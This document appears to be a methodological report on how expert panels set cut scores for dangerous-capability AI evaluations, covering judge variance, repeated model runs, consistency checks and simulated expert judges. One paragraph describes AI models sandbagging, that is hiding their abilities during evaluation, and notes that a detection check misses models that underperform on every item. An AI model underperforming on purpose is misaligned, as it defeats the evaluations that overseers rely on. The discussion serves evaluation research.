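The workshop's experts answered the reverse of the Angoff question. They imagined a model that could solve a given task and estimated how much it would help an attacker, whereas an Angoff judge would imagine a model that is only just dangerous and estimate its chance of solving each task.

Nine experts attended in two groups. Two left after an hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, leaving five with complete estimates. The table shows the averages of those five experts' estimates after discussion.

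| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Suppose a regulator called a model dangerous if it doubled the attackers' chance to 50%. Group A's estimates would put a model that could solve the fourth task over that threshold, but Group B's would not put even a model that could solve the fifth over it. Group A argued that such a model would help many cybercrime groups a great deal because their technical skills are limited. Group B replied that hacking challenges are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems.

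Averaged over the five tasks, the groups' estimates were 17 points apart, but the two experts in Group B differed by only 0.2 points. If only Group B had met, the usual formula would have given a standard error of 0.1 points. Treating the groups as two panels gives a standard error of 8.5 points, half the 17-point difference.

It is unclear how much of this gap came from discussion. The experts' first estimates were already 16 points apart on average. But the groups discussed each task before starting the next, so only the first estimates for the first task came before any discussion of the tasks. The gap on that task was five points. One expert in Group B, who later left early, lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after seeing and discussing colleagues' estimates.

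Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran a longer, modified Delphi study in which nine experts made estimates alone, compared and discussed them, and then revised them alone. The experts considered a ransomware attack on a small company, with ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each gave up to 50 estimates per round. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. No second panel repeated the exercise, so the study can't show how far its estimates depended on the discussion.

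Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

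METR objected that the lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so the survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Anthropic followed up with only the five employees who initially gave a higher answer. Four then chose the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Following up only with people on one side means any corrections move the result in one direction. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

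Staff also differed widely on how much the model helped them. The developer's report, quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*, gives productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If the same 16 employees gave these estimates, the single answer of 700% raised the mean from about 115% to 152%. Anthropic again included an internal survey in its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

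A panel setting a specific AI threshold is likely to be small. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that useful risk estimates require people who know both the dangerous field and AI development, and that such people are rare. Larger panels are possible for broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts to decide which AI risks deserve priority.

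### Five judges and 20 tasks

Suppose five judges give Angoff ratings for 20 tasks. Without published ratings of this kind from an AI panel, the best available assumption is that the judges vary as much as the medical faculty whom Kassab and colleagues studied. The formula for a fixed set of items then gives:

standard error = √(52.64 ÷ 5 + 209.50 ÷ 100) ≈ 3.6 points

With only five judges, the 95% margin is about 2.8 standard errors, or ±10 points. If the panel set the cut at 70%, or 14 tasks, the interval would run from 12 to 16 tasks. The table shows how the result depends on the assumption.

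| Assumption about the judges | Standard error with five judges | 95% margin | Judges needed for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| They vary like the medical faculty | 3.6 points | ±10 | 16 |
| Their severity is twice as spread out | 6.6 | ±18 | 56 |
| They vary like the malware workshop's experts | 4.1 | ±11 | 21 |

Medical lecturers who teach the same course have all met its students, but security experts may disagree about what a dangerous model looks like. The second row may therefore be more accurate than the first.

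The third row uses a judge variance of 81 and an interaction variance of 52, which come from an analysis of variance of the final estimates by the five workshop experts with complete data. These experts had discussed their answers, and they estimated the chance that an attack would succeed rather than the chance that a model would solve a task, so their variance components are only a rough guide to those of Angoff ratings.

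All three rows leave out the panel variance. The workshop's two groups give an estimate of about 141 for it, close to the 136 for multiple-choice items in the Malaysian dental panels, but two groups are too few for a reliable estimate. If the panel variance were only 10, one panel of five judges like the faculty would have a standard error of 4.8 points, and the average of two such panels would have a standard error of 3.4.

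If the 20 tasks are a sample from a larger pool and the cut must also apply to that pool, the standard error for a single panel rises from 3.6 to 3.9 points, not counting any panel effect. With 40 tasks instead of 20, five judges would still have a standard error of 3.4 points on those 40 tasks.

Recruiting more judges is hard. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 experts to get nine, and the malware workshop invited 20 and also got nine. At these rates, a panel of 16 would need 36 to 76 invitations, and a panel of 56 would need 124 to 268.

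### Why better testing demands a better panel

The half-SEM rule makes a small panel look adequate if the model's own score is imprecise. A model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If it has a 70% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and runs each once, its standard error of measurement is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20), or about 10 points. The rule then allows the cut a standard error of 5.1 points, which five judges easily meet. Running each task several times reduces the SEM and tightens the limit:

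| Runs per task | SEM | Largest standard error the rule allows | Judges needed | Combined error with five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 points | 5.1 points | 3 | 10.8 points |
| 2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 25 | 4.8 |

With ten runs per task, a panel of five fails the rule, but the combined error of the score and the cut is less than half what it is with one run. Organisers should therefore not avoid repeated runs to satisfy the rule. At ten runs, the panel is the larger source of error, so it makes sense to add judges next. Increasing the panel from five to 25 would reduce the combined error from 4.8 points to 3.6.

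The SEM would be smaller if the model almost always solved some tasks and often failed others. If its success rate were 95% on half the tasks and 45% on the rest, one run per task would give an SEM of 8.6 points instead of 10.2. The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. If a fault in the testing software makes the model fail a task every time, more runs will not reveal it.

The judges also need to know how many attempts a model gets. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on one attempt has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Experts in the malware workshop asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and some appeared to answer with different assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) later defined "can solve" as solving the task more than nine times out of ten. For Angoff ratings, the clearest question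 is how likely a borderline model is to solve the task on a single attempt with specified tools and a time limit.

### Checking consistency without a borderline model

A panel that sets a threshold before any model reaches it cannot compare its ratings with results from a model at the threshold, but it can use results from weaker models. If existing models solve one task more often than another, a judge should usually give the first a higher rating. A correlation or the misplacement index can measure how closely a judge's ratings follow this order. Tasks that every model solves or every model fails cannot help, because the results do not show which of them is harder.

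Human solving times can supply an order for some of these tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites a finding that a task's difficulty for AI is linearly related to the logarithm of the time people take to do it. But solving times can mislead. Two of the three complete experts in Group A estimated less danger from a model whose hardest task was Unbreakable than from one whose hardest was Network Tools. Unbreakable takes people longer, so the first model should be more capable and able to do both. One of these experts explained that Unbreakable was more tedious and required less creativity, so the ranking, rather than the expert, may have been wrong.

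Organisers can spot some inconsistencies without any test results and ask about them before combining the estimates. In the study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, one expert gave the same estimate for every task linked to a risk factor. Another estimate, for a world with AI assistance, was three times lower than the baseline without AI.

Item response models can predict success rates for AI models that do not exist yet. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested 11 AI agents on 250 security tasks, four times each, and fitted a Rasch model to the results. The four strongest agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a predicted 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty. An agent one unit more able on the same curve would have a 90% chance. An analyst could use such predictions as conditional probabilities to calculate the index C for a judge whose borderline model is stronger than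 any existing one.

The further the borderline model is from existing ones, the more these predictions depend on the shape of the curves. Suppose the best current model solves each of two tasks 20% of the time. If one task has a discrimination of 0.5 and the other of 2, a model one unit more able would solve the first 29% of the time and the second 65%. A judge who gave both tasks the same rating would look inconsistent, even though the best current model solves them equally often.

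Discriminations are hard to estimate because there are far fewer AI models than examinees in a typical school test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. They split the models in half, chose the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half and re-estimated those items' discriminations in the other. On one benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their original discrimination. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 68%. These benchmarks mostly measured refusals and truthfulness, but a capability evaluation with few test-takers would have a similar problem.

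Two other limitations apply even with many models. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that a task's estimated difficulty can also reflect strict scoring or an infeasible task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that models can differ systematically in which items favour them, so the order of task difficulty could be different for a borderline model than for today's models. A low C is therefore a reason to ask a judge for an explanation, but weak grounds for removing that judge.

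Models might also hide their abilities during tests, which would distort both the checks and the final comparison with the cut. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave differently when they were being evaluated, then looked for unlikely patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. They caught at least 80% of cases in which models changed their behaviour on only some items, while also flagging 10% of ordinary models. The check can miss a model that performs worse on every item, because its pattern may look like that of a weaker model.

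A panel can also have judges repeat their ratings without needing test results or an assumption about future models. The repeated ratings show which of a judge's opinions stay the same, but not whether the model the judge imagined is plausible.

### Language models as extra judges

Language models could make a panel larger at little cost. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants considered simulated experts promising. In the medical study, the five language models agreed with one another more closely than the ten faculty members did.

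The five models' cut scores in Kassab and colleagues' study ranged from 66% to 72%, while the faculty's ranged from 59% to 81%. The models' explanations suggest that their closer agreement did not come from a shared description of the borderline student. Grok described a student who makes predictable errors, DeepSeek used grade averages to find students near the pass mark, and MedGemma referred mainly to the difficulty of the items. The models may have relied on the same grade data or on similar training, and the explanations they gave afterwards may not reflect how they produced their ratings.

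In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on a task closer to a threshold panel's. They gave the models the success rates of several AI agents on cybersecurity benchmarks and asked them to estimate another agent's withheld rate. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average. The average of the other agents' rates would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

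The models did so well largely because they recognised the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and real results fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Name recognition can't help with a borderline model that nobody has built. On one benchmark, the estimates were also furthest off when the withheld agent was better than all the others. A panel faces the same situation when it sets a threshold above current models.

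Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware workshop with panels of simulated experts. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by five points on average, and the two human groups differed by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from Group B. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated more danger than either group. GPT-5.1's close agreement with Group A does not show that Group A was right, because both may have made the same assumption about how well hacking challenges represent real attacks.

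Other simulated experts have estimated less risk than people. Murray, Quarks and colleagues created five personas with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The personas also sometimes estimated less danger from a more capable model. Since the direction of the difference depends on the model and the question, organisers cannot correct it by adding a fixed number of points.

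Using several personas on one model does not solve the problem of shared error, because five such personas are much closer to one judge than to five. In a replication of the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

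Adding language models as judges improves a cut score only if their shared error is small enough. Suppose five people and five language models each rate the 20 tasks, their ratings vary as they did in the medical study, and organisers average the two groups' cut scores. The table shows the standard error of that average. The standard error of the cut score from the five people alone is 3.6 points.

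| Typical error shared by all the language models | Standard error of the combined cut |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.4 |

Adding the language models improves the cut only if their shared error is typically below about six points, and the spread of their ratings can't show whether it is. It is safer to report the language models' cut separately and use it to find tasks worth discussing. If many models from different developers predict that a borderline model will solve a task and the human judges do not, one group's ratings may reflect something about the task that the other group's ratings leave out.

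### Lowering the cut by a margin of error

Examiners sometimes lower a cut score so that competent candidates don't fail because of a bad day. The medical school did this by subtracting one standard error of measurement, which let more students pass. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a high score triggers safeguards, so lowering the cut would flag more models.

Lowering the cut score makes sense if missing a dangerous model is worse than putting safeguards on a harmless one. With an unadjusted cut, a model exactly at the true threshold has about an even chance of scoring below the cut and going without safeguards. If the errors are normally distributed and their size is known, lowering the cut by one combined error would flag such a model 84% of the time, and lowering it by 1.64 combined errors would flag it 95% of the time.

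With more precise measurement, this protection causes fewer false alarms. For a panel of five with a cut of 70%, a 95% chance of catching a borderline model requires lowering the cut to about 52% with one run per task, or 62% with ten. A model whose true score is ten points below the threshold would exceed the 52% cut about three-quarters of the time with one run per task, but would exceed the 62% cut only about a third of the time with ten.

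The margin should include the model's SEM, the standard error of the cut and, if organisers have an estimate of it, the panel variance. With ten runs, a panel variance of 10 would increase the margin from eight points to nine and a half. No multiple of the standard error protects against a mistake shared by every panel, such as choosing tasks that have little to do with real attacks.

Judges should give their best estimates and leave the safety margin to the organisers. If judges deliberately imagine a weaker model to be cautious, and the organisers then lower the cut as well, caution is applied twice and nobody can tell how large the total margin is. If the organisers publish both the original cut and the lowered one, people who weigh the two kinds of mistake differently can choose another margin.

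### A specification for a small panel

For an evaluation with 20 tasks, organisers could use the following procedure:

1. Define the danger, the model's tools, the time limit and the number of attempts, then run a pilot with at least five judges. Use it to find ambiguous questions and make a first estimate of the variance components. Because a pilot this small can greatly underestimate the differences in severity, plan for more variation than it shows.
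2. Train two panels of eight judges separately, with different leaders. Each judge should rate every task alone, in random order, before any discussion. Participants in the malware workshop said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed their estimates upwards. That workshop allowed 15 minutes per task, so 20 tasks would take about five hours and should be spread over more than one session.
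3. Ask the judges to rate the tasks again several weeks later, and run each model at least ten times on every task.
4. Fix the screening rule before the judges rate anything. One option is to exclude judges whose ratings correlate below 0.38 with existing models' success rates. With 20 tasks, a judge rating at random would pass about 5% of the time, and a judge whose ratings would correlate at 0.6 over many tasks would fail about 11% of the time. Check the tasks for faults first, and don't make exceptions after seeing the cut.
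5. Average the two panels' cuts unless they differ by more than about eight points. If judges vary like the medical faculty, chance differences between individual judges would produce a larger gap only about 5% of the time, so organisers should find out what the panels understood differently.
6. Publish each judge's ratings from before the discussion, both panels' cuts, the standard error, any exclusions and any safety margin. With judges like the medical faculty, the standard error would be 2 points without a panel effect and 3 points with a panel variance of 10.
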